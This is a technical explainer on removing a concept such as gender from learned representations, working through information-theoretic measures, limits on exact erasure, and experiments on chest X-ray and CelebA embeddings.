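# Removing a concept from a learned representation: exact independence, total variation distance and bounds on the information that remains

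## What does it mean to remove a concept from a representation?

Concept erasure alters the numbers a machine-learning system uses to represent its data so that an observer can no longer infer a chosen attribute, or concept, from them. The concept might be the gender of a text's author, the text's topic, or the style of a picture. The goal is usually to remove the concept and keep everything else.

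A representation is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred values that a neural network computes from a word, a photograph or a document. Training adjusts the network to do well at some task, such as predicting which words occur together, without engineers assigning meanings to the individual values. Items that play similar roles in the data end up with vectors that are close to one another. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept" for a property that such neighbours share, such as whether a photograph shows an indoor scene or how old the author of a text is. One vector carries many of these properties across the same coordinates, so there is usually no single coordinate that can be deleted to remove a concept.

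Gender in word vectors is the classic case. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding (a table with one vector per word) that the word2vec program had learned from Google News articles. The vector for *man* minus the vector for *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, and regularities like this make embeddings useful. It is also close to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*. Word2vec learned this pattern without gender labels, from the words that tend to appear around each word. The pattern doesn't simply reflect how often two words appear side by side: "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what readers expect, yet *nurse* is closer to *woman* than to *man*.

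The usual reason for removing a concept is fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an organisation that builds a résumé-screening system and wants to ensure that a candidate's gender does not affect hiring. It also considers a company that shares representations with customers and wants to protect the people whose data went into those representations. The company cannot know how customers will use them, so it has to protect against every use.

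Researchers also erase concepts to find out what a model relies on. If they remove all information about parts of speech from a language model's internal vectors and its predictions get much worse, the model was probably using parts of speech. Developers of image generators erase concepts to stop the model from producing certain content, such as sexual imagery or pictures in a living artist's style.

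### From gender directions to image generators

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a few directions in the embedding space captured much of the gender bias, and they used pairs such as *she* and *he* to locate them. Their edit moved *nurse* to an equal distance from *he* and *she* but left *queen* female. Schmidt independently proposed deleting the gender dimensions for every word, which is closer to what erasure now means. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an iterative method that trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the vectors onto the directions that the classifier ignores, and repeats. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the loop with a formula that makes the smallest average change to the vectors needed for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor does better on the concept than a constant guess.

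A nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept when every linear one fails. Several groups have therefore mapped the vectors into a nonlinear feature space and done the linear erasure there, or trained a neural network to do the erasing. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that existing methods were still vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries and proposed a gradual method. *MANCE* (2026) introduces a correction that can be added to any earlier method and keeps the edited vectors near the region that natural ones occupy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear methods have strong empirical results but limited guarantees of complete erasure. Researchers working on text-to-image models also use "erasure" for changing the generator itself to remove a concept from the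 images it produces.

### The setting: C, X and Z

Three random variables describe all of these cases. $C$ is the concept, here with two values, 0 and 1. $X$ is the original representation. $Z$ is what an observer gets to see, either an edited representation or a generated output. (The letters vary in the literature. Belrose and colleagues write Z for the concept, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls it A.) For representations, an erasure function $f$ turns $X$ into $Z$, possibly with some added randomness that has nothing to do with $C$:

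$$C \to X \to Z.$$

The chain means that $Z$ and $C$ are independent once $X$ is known. The arrows do not imply causation. The function $f$ does not take $C$ as an input. Its designer may need labelled examples to construct it, but afterwards it must work on people whose gender nobody has recorded. Erasure would be easier if $f$ also had access to each person's label, because it could then treat the two groups differently.

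### How to measure what Z says about C

One toy example illustrates all the definitions. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women ($C=1$) and half are men ($C=0$), and the representation of a résumé is a code of 1, 2 or 3. Before any erasure, the firm releases the code unchanged, so $Z = X$.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women ($P_1$) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Men ($P_0$) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
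| All applicants | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

$P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of $Z$ given $C=1$ and $C=0$. The definitions follow Polyanskiy and Wu's graduate textbook *Information Theory* (2023), except at one point noted below. All logarithms are base 2, so information is measured in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats instead. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

**Entropy** is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has observed anything:

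$$H(C) = \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{1}{P(c)}.$$

When equal numbers of applicants are women and men, the entropy of gender is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary variable. If nine applicants in ten were women, it would be 0.469 bits, because a guess of "woman" would usually be right.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has seen $Z$:

$$H(C\mid Z) = \sum_z P(z)\,H(C\mid Z=z).$$

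Among applicants with code 1, three in four are women, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about gender. Code 2 is uninformative, so the full bit remains. Among applicants with code 3, one in six is a woman, which leaves 0.650 bits. The average, weighted by the codes' probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, is 0.820 bits.

**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

$$I(C;Z) = H(C) - H(C\mid Z) = 1 - 0.820 = 0.180 \text{ bits}.$$

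The mutual information between $C$ and $Z$ is zero exactly when they are independent. It is an average over the values of $Z$, so a value that occurs once in a thousand cases and reveals the concept completely adds only about a thousandth of a bit.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares two distributions through the logarithm of their ratio:

$$D(P_1\|P_0) = \sum_z P_1(z)\log_2\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)}.$$

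In this example, $D(P_1\|P_0) = 0.6\log_2 3 + 0.3\log_2 1 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.719$ bits, or 0.498 nats. $D(P_0\|P_1)$ is 0.844 bits, so the divergence depends on the order of the distributions and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. $D(P_1\|P_0)$ would be infinite if no man ever received code 1 but some women did, because code 1 would then prove that the applicant was a woman.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P_1+P_0)$:

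$$\mathrm{JS}(P_1,P_0) = \tfrac12 D(P_1\|M) + \tfrac12 D(P_0\|M).$$

The two divergences are 0.192 and 0.168 bits, and half their sum is 0.180 bits. This equals the mutual information, which is the average divergence of $P_1$ and $P_0$ from the overall distribution of $Z$, weighted by how common each group is. When the groups are equally common, the overall distribution is $M$ and both weights are one half, so the two formulas are the same. Polyanskiy and Wu leave out the factors of one half, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is twice the one used here, and inequalities taken from their book need to be adjusted for this factor of two.

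**Total variation distance** is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) = \max_E\,|P_1(E)-P_0(E)| = \tfrac12\sum_z |P_1(z)-P_0(z)|.$$

The event "code 1" has probability 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. No other event has a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.4. This distance has no unit and always lies between 0 and 1.

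For continuous vectors, integrals take the place of most of these sums.

### What processing can and cannot do

The **data-processing inequality** states that for any chain $C \to X \to Z$,

$$I(C;Z) \le I(C;X).$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that $X$ and $Z$ together carry about $C$ splits up in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

$$I(C;X) + I(C;Z\mid X) = I(C;Z) + I(C;X\mid Z).$$

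A conditional term such as $I(C;Z\mid X)$ measures the information $Z$ adds about $C$ once $X$ is known. In this chain $Z$ adds nothing, so that term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the parallel result that passing two distributions through the same processing step cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation distance between them.

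An eraser therefore cannot add information about $C$ by accident. More importantly, the inequality also applies to any processing of $Z$ after release. However large a classifier a customer trains on $Z$, its output will hold no more information about $C$ than $Z$ does. If $Z$ holds none, an adversary whose only evidence is $Z$ can learn nothing about $C$ from it. The inequality limits the amount of information, not how easy it is to extract. Further processing may well rearrange $Z$ so that a simple classifier finds information it had missed, so the failure of one weak probe (a classifier trained to predict $C$ from $Z$) is little evidence that $Z$ holds no information about $C$.

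The firm with the three résumé codes could use several erasers. Each eraser below is a deterministic function of $X$, so the information $Z$ keeps about $X$, measured as $I(X;Z)$, equals the entropy of $Z$.

| Eraser | TV | Leakage $I(C;Z)$, bits | Kept $I(X;Z)$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.180 | 1.571 |
| Merge codes 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.971 |
| Merge codes 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
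| Always output the same code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging codes 2 and 3 removes almost a third of the information about gender but does not change the total variation distance, because an observer can still see code 1, and its probability still differs by 0.4 between women and men. The same distance can therefore correspond to different amounts of information, and the inequalities used to convert one into the other give only bounds.

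The last row shows why removing a concept is easy if nothing else is required. A constant output is independent of gender, race, age and everything else, and so is pure noise. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues mention both methods but dismiss them because they preserve nothing of the original representation. In the table, the constant output does as well as merging codes 1 and 3 in the leakage columns, and the two differ only in the final column.

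So the problem has to include utility, which is what $Z$ keeps of the original. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* writes it as an optimisation over erasure functions:

$$\max_f\, I(X;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(C;Z)\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number of bits. Setting $\delta = 0$ demands exact independence. In the toy example a cheap solution exists because codes 1 and 3 together happen to cover seven in ten applicants of either sex. Other figures would not be so kind, and a designer might then prefer ε-independence, which allows a total variation distance of up to some small $\varepsilon$.

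Measuring utility in bits has a drawback, because $I(X;Z)$ counts a bit about professional experience the same as a bit about the résumé's font. Experimenters often measure accuracy on a specific task instead. Belrose and colleagues erased the linearly readable gender information from the vectors that BERT, a language model, computes for short biographies, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. This drop is small, but it was measured on only one task, and the erasure protects only against linear classifiers.

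## What does exact independence require, and when can it be reached?

Exact independence requires $Z$ to have the same distribution whichever value $C$ takes. As long as both values of $C$ occur, the following statements are equivalent:

- $P_1 = P_0$.
- $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) = 0$.
- $I(C;Z) = 0$.
- No classifier of any kind predicts $C$ from $Z$ better than a guess from the prior, meaning a guess based only on how common each value of $C$ is.

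The total variation distance is zero only when $P_1$ and $P_0$ give every value the same probability. For the mutual information, write $P_Z$ for the overall distribution of $Z$. Then

$$I(C;Z) = P(C{=}1)\,D(P_1\|P_Z) + P(C{=}0)\,D(P_0\|P_Z).$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for identical distributions. The sum is therefore zero only if $P_1$ and $P_0$ both equal $P_Z$, which makes them equal to each other.

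Whether a classifier can use $Z$ to beat the prior depends on how it is scored. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability for each value of $C$ and receives a penalty of $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest possible average penalty is $H(C)$ without $Z$ and $H(C\mid Z)$ with it. The difference is the mutual information $I(C;Z)$, so some classifier beats the prior exactly when $I(C;Z)$ is positive.

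Plain accuracy can miss the dependence when one group is much larger than the other. If nine in ten applicants in the example with three résumé codes are women, then women with code 3 outnumber men with it by nine to five, even though a man is five times as likely as a woman to have that code. The best guess is "woman" for every code, which is right 90% of the time with or without $Z$, although the total variation distance is 0.4. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, detects the dependence. A classifier that guesses "woman" for code 1 and "man" otherwise is right about 60% of women and 80% of men, so its balanced accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for any constant guess. Whenever the distributions differ, some event $E$ has $P_1(E) > P_0(E)$, and guessing $C=1$ when $E$ happens and $C=0$ otherwise gives a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_1(E)-P_0(E))$.

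Linear guardedness is much weaker than exact independence, because it requires only that the two groups have the same mean. If $Z$ is $-1$ or $1$ for women and $-2$ or $2$ for men, with equal probability in each group, both means are zero and no linear predictor works, but squaring $Z$ always reveals the gender.

### The ceiling on utility

A constant output satisfies all four statements, so the interesting question is how much of $X$ can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* answers it under five assumptions:

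1. $C \to X \to Z$ is a chain, so the eraser works from $X$ alone.
2. $X$ and $Z$ each have finitely many possible values.
3. $C$ has finitely many possible values.
4. The groups have disjoint supports: no value of $X$ occurs in more than one group, so $X$ always determines $C$.
5. $X$ has more possible values than $C$.

The finiteness assumptions are mild. An embedding of English words has one vector per word, so it contains finitely many vectors even though each coordinate is a real number. The fourth assumption is strong, and the résumé codes violate it.

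A four-value example satisfies all five. Let $X$ be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let $C=1$ when $X$ is at least 2. As before, $C$ can stand for gender, and the parity of $X$ can stand for whether the applicant has professional experience. $X$ carries 2 bits, and one of them is $C$.

| $X$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, $C$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experience, $X \bmod 2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

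Now release $Z = X \bmod 2$. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability for men and for women, so it leaks nothing about gender, and it keeps 1 bit of $X$. No exact eraser can keep more. To see why, split up the information that $Z$ carries about $X$ and $C$ together, as in the proof of the data-processing inequality:

$$I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z\mid C) - I(C;Z\mid X).$$

Exact independence makes the first term on the right zero, and the chain makes the last one zero. That leaves

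$$I(X;Z) = I(X;Z\mid C) \le H(X\mid C).$$

The ceiling $H(X\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows the concept. In the example it is 1 bit. (Without exact independence, the first term stays in the sum, so $\delta$ bits of leakage could raise the ceiling by at most $\delta$.) An eraser reaches the ceiling exactly when $H(X\mid Z,C)=0$, which means that $Z$ and $C$ together determine $X$. In the example, a woman with $Z=1$ must have had $X=3$.

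Linear erasure does badly here because the eraser would have to output a constant. The mean of $X$ is 0.5 for men and 2.5 for women, so $aX+b$ has equal means in the two groups only if $a=0$.

### When can anything survive at all?

According to the paper's feasibility lemma, exact erasure is achievable if $X$ has more values than $C$, or if the smallest principal inertia component is zero. As the lemma is worded, neither condition is needed, because a constant output always achieves exact erasure. The proof instead concerns the ratio $I(C;Z)/I(X;Z)$, the leakage per bit of utility, and uses a 2017 result by Calmon and colleagues that bounds the lowest value this ratio can take.

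The first principal inertia component is the largest squared correlation between any function of $X$ and any function of $C$. Each later component is the largest squared correlation among functions uncorrelated with those that gave the earlier components. The components matter for feasibility only when $X$ has no more values than $C$. In that case, if the smallest component is zero, some non-constant function of $X$ is uncorrelated with every function of $C$, and an eraser can be built on that function.

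When $X$ has more values than $C$, counting shows that such a function always exists. With a binary concept, look for a function $g$ whose average is the same in both groups:

$$\sum_x g(x)\,\big[P(x\mid C{=}1) - P(x\mid C{=}0)\big] = 0.$$

If $X$ has three values, $g$ consists of three numbers. One equation leaves two degrees of freedom. Constant functions account for only one, so some non-constant $g$ also solves the equation. Let $Z$ be a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + t\,g(x)$, with $t > 0$ small enough to keep this probability between 0 and 1. The coin comes up 1 equally often in both groups but still depends on $X$. If $X$ has only two values and depends on $C$, the only solutions are constants, so every exact eraser removes all information about $X$.

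This argument does not rely on disjoint supports. At the résumé firm, all three codes occurred among both genders, and merging codes 1 and 3 still made the code exactly independent of gender while keeping 0.881 bits.

### Reaching the ceiling

Disjoint supports matter for reaching the ceiling because they let the eraser determine the group from $X$ and treat each group differently without being given $C$. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this to construct what it calls perfect erasure functions.

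Exact independence is easy to reach when every group has the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order. For example, three groups might each have four values with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The eraser gives the same new name to the value with probability 0.1 in each group, another name to the value with probability 0.2, and so on. All groups then have the same distribution over the new names, and within a group each name still identifies one original value. $Z = X \bmod 2$ is an eraser of this kind.

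If the lists differ, no such renaming exists, and the paper uses a random eraser instead. It chooses one target distribution $Q$ for $Z$ and maps every group onto it. Within a group, the mapping amounts to a coupling, a joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$ that has the group's own distribution on one side and $Q$ on the other. The information kept within group $c$ is

$$I(X;Z\mid C{=}c) = H(X\mid C{=}c) + H(Q) - H(X,Z\mid C{=}c).$$

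Once $Q$ is fixed, only the last term can change, so the best choice is the minimum entropy coupling. This has the smallest joint entropy and so pairs values as nearly one-to-one as the probabilities allow. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. To choose $Q$, the paper compares each group's own distribution with candidates found by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide which candidate to try next. The groups' own distributions often did better.

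For example, suppose men and women are equally common and share no values. Men have two values with probability 1/2 each, and women have two values with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The ceiling is the average of the two groups' entropies, 1 and 0.811 bits, which is 0.906 bits.

| Target $Q$ | Kept for men, bits | Kept for women, bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's distribution (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.311 | 0.656 |
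| Women's distribution (3/4, 1/4) | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.561 |
| Three outputs (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1 | 0.811 | 0.906 |

The last row reaches the ceiling, which the paper claims is impossible for unequal groups. The paper's proof covers only deterministic erasers. A random eraser can send men's first value to output 1 and their second to outputs 2 and 3 with equal probability. It sends women's common value to output 1 with probability 2/3 and to output 2 otherwise, and their rare value to output 3. The outputs then have the same distribution for men and women, and anyone who knows both the output and the gender can work out $X$.

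This generalises to any finite groups with disjoint supports. The general construction lays each group's probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, then cuts the interval at every boundary from every group. $Z$ is one of the resulting pieces, drawn at random from those inside $X$'s own segment in proportion to their length. In every group, the probability of drawing a piece equals its length, so $Z$ is independent of $C$. Within a group, each piece belongs to only one value of $X$. The paper describes the best $Q$ for unequal groups as an open question, but this construction gives an answer if $Z$ may have more values than each group has.

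Slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* go further and state that exact erasure is feasible "if and only if" the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, which contradicts the feasibility lemma. The permutation condition is correct for reaching the ceiling with a deterministic map under the five assumptions.

For the résumé codes, where the groups overlap, $H(X\mid C)$ is 1.390 bits, but an eraser that achieves exact independence can keep at most 0.881 bits. An applicant is a woman with probability 3/4 given code 1, 1/2 given code 2 and 1/6 given code 3. Under exact independence, this probability must still be 1/2 after an observer has seen $Z$. Code 1's probability is 1/4 above 1/2 and code 3's is 1/3 below, so they balance only if the two codes remain in the ratio 4 to 3, which is their ratio among all applicants. $Z$ therefore cannot change the odds between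 codes 1 and 3, and can reveal only whether the code was 2. Merging codes 1 and 3 preserves all of that information, so it reaches the 0.881-bit limit.

Reaching the ceiling does not guarantee a useful output either. In the four-value example, the eraser could merge 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. It would leak nothing about gender, and $I(X;Z)$ would be 1 bit, the same as for $X \bmod 2$. But each output would cover one experienced applicant type and one inexperienced type, so an employer could learn nothing about experience from $Z$ alone.

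### Continuous representations and MUtE

*MUtE* ("maximum utility-preserving erasure"; Saillenfest, 2026) extends the construction to continuous vectors. It replaces the renaming for each group with a smooth invertible map $f_c$ for each class, which carries that class's distribution onto a target shared by all classes. After each vector is mapped by its own class's $f_c$, the classes have identical distributions, and anyone who knows the class can invert its map to recover $X$.

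Infinitely many families of maps do this, just as there was more than one way to pair up the four values. Saillenfest chooses among them using the counterfactuals that the maps also define. Sending a man's vector through $f_0$ and then backwards through $f_1$ gives a vector distributed like a woman's, and both vectors have the same erased version. Researchers have often found that concepts such as gender correspond roughly to a fixed shift in the vectors of language models, so MUtE favours maps under which the counterfactual is close to such a shift.

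The method works in small steps, each of which rotates all the vectors and then reshapes every coordinate separately so that, within each class, its values follow a standard bell curve. The first reshaping moves each class's median to the origin, which accounts for most of the shift. Further rotations reveal dependence between coordinates that earlier steps missed, and the steps repeat until the classes match closely enough.

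Which map to apply depends on the class, but the eraser is given only $X$, so it needs a classifier to predict the class. For the theory, Saillenfest assumes that this classifier is never wrong and that every class has positive density everywhere. These assumptions can't both hold exactly, because positive density everywhere means that any vector could have come from any class. He treats the perfect classifier as an idealisation and notes that real classes overlap.

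A one-dimensional example shows the effect of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose women's values follow a bell curve centred on 1 and men's a bell curve centred on −1, both with standard deviation 1, and the groups are equally common. The obvious maps subtract 1 from women's values and add 1 to men's. With perfect labels, this makes the two distributions identical, both centred on 0. If the best classifier's guesses replace the labels, it guesses "woman" for positive values and is wrong about 16% of each group. A woman at −0.5 therefore moves up to 0.5 instead of down to −1.5. Afterwards, about 16% of women have values above 1, but only 0.1% of men do. The total variation distance falls from 0.68 to 0.27. More rounds of fitting to the true labels would not remove the classifier's mistakes.

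Saillenfest's formula for the damage averages, over misclassified points, the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's density to the predicted class's density. The derivation assumes that correctly and wrongly classified points from one class never land in the same place. In the one-dimensional example they do, and the formula gives a penalty of about −0.17 nats. A negative penalty would mean mistakes had brought the women closer to the target than a perfect match. The formula is therefore an unreliable measure of the damage, although the conclusion that mistakes prevent an exact match is right for this example.

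This construction fails when the classes overlap, but exact erasure can still be possible. In the same example, $Z=|X|$ is exactly independent of gender because the two bell curves are mirror images about zero. $Z$ still reveals how far a value is from zero, but it merges $x$ with $-x$ within each class, so even someone who knows the class can't always recover $X$ from it.

### What an observer with other knowledge can still learn

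If $Z$ is exactly independent of $C$, an observer who sees only $Z$ learns nothing about $C$, but an observer with other evidence may still learn about $C$ from $Z$. For example, let $C$ and $W$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $Z$ be their exclusive-or, which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. $Z$ is independent of $C$, so $I(C;Z)=0$, and it is also independent of $W$. But someone who knows $W$ can determine $C$ from $Z$, so $I(C;Z\mid W)=1$ bit.

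The résumé eraser that merges 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 has this form, with $W$ as professional experience. An employer who already knows from an interview whether an applicant has experience could work out their gender from $Z$. The same employer would learn nothing new from $Z = X \bmod 2$, although both erasers pass every test of exact independence.

In that example a better eraser was available because gender and experience were unrelated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that there is no such way out when $C$ and $W$ are associated. They study hospitals that share vectors computed from medical images for an authorised task, such as detecting a disease $W$, and want to hide a sensitive attribute $C$. They separate two ways of learning $C$. A recipient might infer it from $W$ alone, because the two are associated, which the authors call imputation. Or the vectors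 might reveal $C$ even among patients with the same $W$, which is conditional leakage. Measure the association by

$$\beta = P(W{=}1\mid C{=}1) - P(W{=}1\mid C{=}0).$$

Their proposition has a version for exact independence. If $\beta \ne 0$ and $Z$ is independent of $C$, then no score computed from $Z$ can be both informative about $W$ and independent of $C$ among people with the same $W$.

To prove it, suppose that a score is independent of $C$ among people with the same $W$. For any event $E$ about the score, let $h_w$ be its probability given $W=w$. The probability of $E$ within group $c$ is then $h_0 + P(W{=}1\mid C{=}c)\,(h_1-h_0)$, and the difference between the groups is

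$$P(E\mid C{=}1) - P(E\mid C{=}0) = \beta\,(h_1-h_0).$$

Independence from $C$ makes the left side zero. Since $\beta$ is not zero, $h_1=h_0$ for every event, so the score is useless for predicting $W$. A custodian must therefore give up at least one of exact independence from $C$, protection against observers who know $W$, and usefulness for predicting $W$. In the fairness literature, this is called the incompatibility of "independence" and "separation".

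The proposition's other version replaces independence with equal means. If a linear eraser equalises the means of the two groups and $\beta \ne 0$, any linear score that is still informative about $W$ must have a mean that depends on $C$ for at least one value of $W$. The experiments test this version, using LEACE and other linear erasers but none that aims at exact independence.

The main experiment uses 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. $W$ is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and $C$ is the presence of a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest, so $\beta$ is about 0.77. He and colleagues computed vectors with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and trained the eraser on different patients from the attackers. The attackers were a linear classifier and a small neural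 network, each trained on erased vectors with known tube labels. The table gives results for whichever attacker did better on held-out data, except where it specifies the linear one.

The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In the rows marked "same diagnosis", the attacker knows $W$ and the score compares only patients with the same $W$. TC-LEACE, the paper's own variant of LEACE, equalises the means of the tube and no-tube groups within each diagnosis instead of overall.

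| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors still contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker can use the vectors to predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). A linear probe would not detect this on the data used to fit LEACE, where it scores exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. Comparing the vectors with the diagnosis would not reveal it either, because the attack from vectors alone scores 0.804, while prediction from the diagnosis alone scores 0.886.

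Most of that 0.771 is probably not due to the conflict in the proposition. LEACE's guarantee does not cover neural networks, and an attacker on new patients can also exploit errors in the fitted eraser. In a follow-up analysis that isolates the effect better, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same vectors it would release, so that the overall means were exactly equal there, and used a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis. The attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. Under TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage that the proposition forces on linear scores is therefore present here, but small.

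The loss of usefulness is larger. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC by 0.176, because removing the overall difference between patients with and without tubes also removed much of the signal for the disease. TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. The comparison is limited by the small number of images with a tube but no pneumothorax, only 34 in each test set.

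He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Attackers who knew $W$ still reached average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE, mostly through neural networks. A linear attacker on vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third, which fits the theory. TC-LEACE preserved more usefulness than LEACE mainly for those strongly associated pairs, where it removed about two thirds of the loss LEACE caused on comparisons between people who differed in both attributes. Over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly associated, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance.

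## How does total variation distance define approximate independence?

An eraser fitted to real data rarely makes the two groups' distributions identical. In the example with two bell curves, a classifier's mistakes left a total variation distance of 0.27. ε-independence turns this distance into a criterion by setting a limit on it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le\varepsilon.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ demands exact independence, and $\varepsilon=1$ allows anything. The unedited résumé codes meet the criterion only for $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 or more.

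Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) define ε-independence this way for image generators in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. $C$ records whether a prompt contains the concept, such as an artist's name, and $Z$ is the generated image, which they call $X$. They designed their training method, SCORE, to achieve exact independence, but add the weaker definition because they accept that exact independence is rarely achieved in practice.

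Fairness researchers use the same inequality. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, call a representation $Z$ γ-fair if the total variation distance between its distributions in two groups is at most $\gamma$. They let $Z$ depend on the group label as well as on $X$, which is not allowed for an erasure function. But the criterion depends only on the distributions of $Z$, so it is identical to ε-independence.

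### Averaging over outputs

Rassouli and Gündüz (2018), in *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure*, start from the observer's beliefs instead. They consider people who share data in return for a service, such as electricity readings that also reveal daily habits. Their measure is the distance between what an observer believes about $C$ before and after seeing $Z$, averaged over the values of $Z$:

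$$T(C;Z)=\sum_z P(z)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{C\mid Z=z},\,P_C).$$

Seeing résumé code 1 changes the probability that an applicant is a woman by 1/4, code 2 leaves it unchanged, and code 3 changes it by 1/3. The average change is $0.4\times\tfrac14+0.3\times0+0.3\times\tfrac13=0.2$, half the total variation distance between the code distributions for women and men.

The ratio depends on how common the concept is. Write $\pi$ for $P(C{=}1)$. Bayes' rule gives

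$$P(z)\,\big[P(C{=}1\mid z)-\pi\big]=\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[P_1(z)-P_0(z)\big],$$

and adding up the absolute values over $z$ gives

$$T(C;Z)=2\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).$$

$T$ is also the total variation distance between the joint distribution of $C$ and $Z$ and the product of their marginals, which is the joint distribution they would have if independent. Swapping $C$ and $Z$ doesn't change this distance, so $T$ is symmetric, contrary to a remark by Rassouli and Gündüz.

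The factor $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is at most one half, and it is small for a rare concept. If 1% of patients have a disease, the factor is 0.0198. A hospital that published every patient's diagnosis would then have $T\approx0.02$, which could be mistaken for strong privacy. Even a guarantee that $T\le0.01$ would allow a distance of about 0.5 between the distributions for patients with and without the disease.

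Rassouli and Gündüz also mention earlier work that replaces the average with the maximum over outputs. Of the three measures in the table, the maximum is the most sensitive to outputs that occur rarely but reveal a lot. In the "rare giveaway" column, women and men are equally common, one woman in a thousand receives a code that no man receives, and everyone else receives the same code.

| | Résumé codes | Rare giveaway | 1% disease, fully revealed |
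|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups, $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$ | 0.4 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average change in belief, $T$ | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0198 |
| Largest change in belief | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The distance between groups does not depend on how common the concept is, so it detects the exposed patients that the average misses. But it can stay small when the representation reveals the concept only in rare cases. A designer who must protect every individual would also need to limit the largest change in belief, which would rule out even erasers that fail only once in a thousand cases.

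### What a given ε guarantees

Suppose the two values of $C$ are equally common. An observer who sees $z$ does best by guessing the group in which $z$ is more likely, and is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\sum_z\max\{P_1(z),P_0(z)\}=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\big)\le\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. For the résumé codes, the best guess is right 70% of the time, the same as the balanced accuracy calculated earlier. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, no observer who has only $Z$ can be right more than 50.5% of the time, however much computing power they have.

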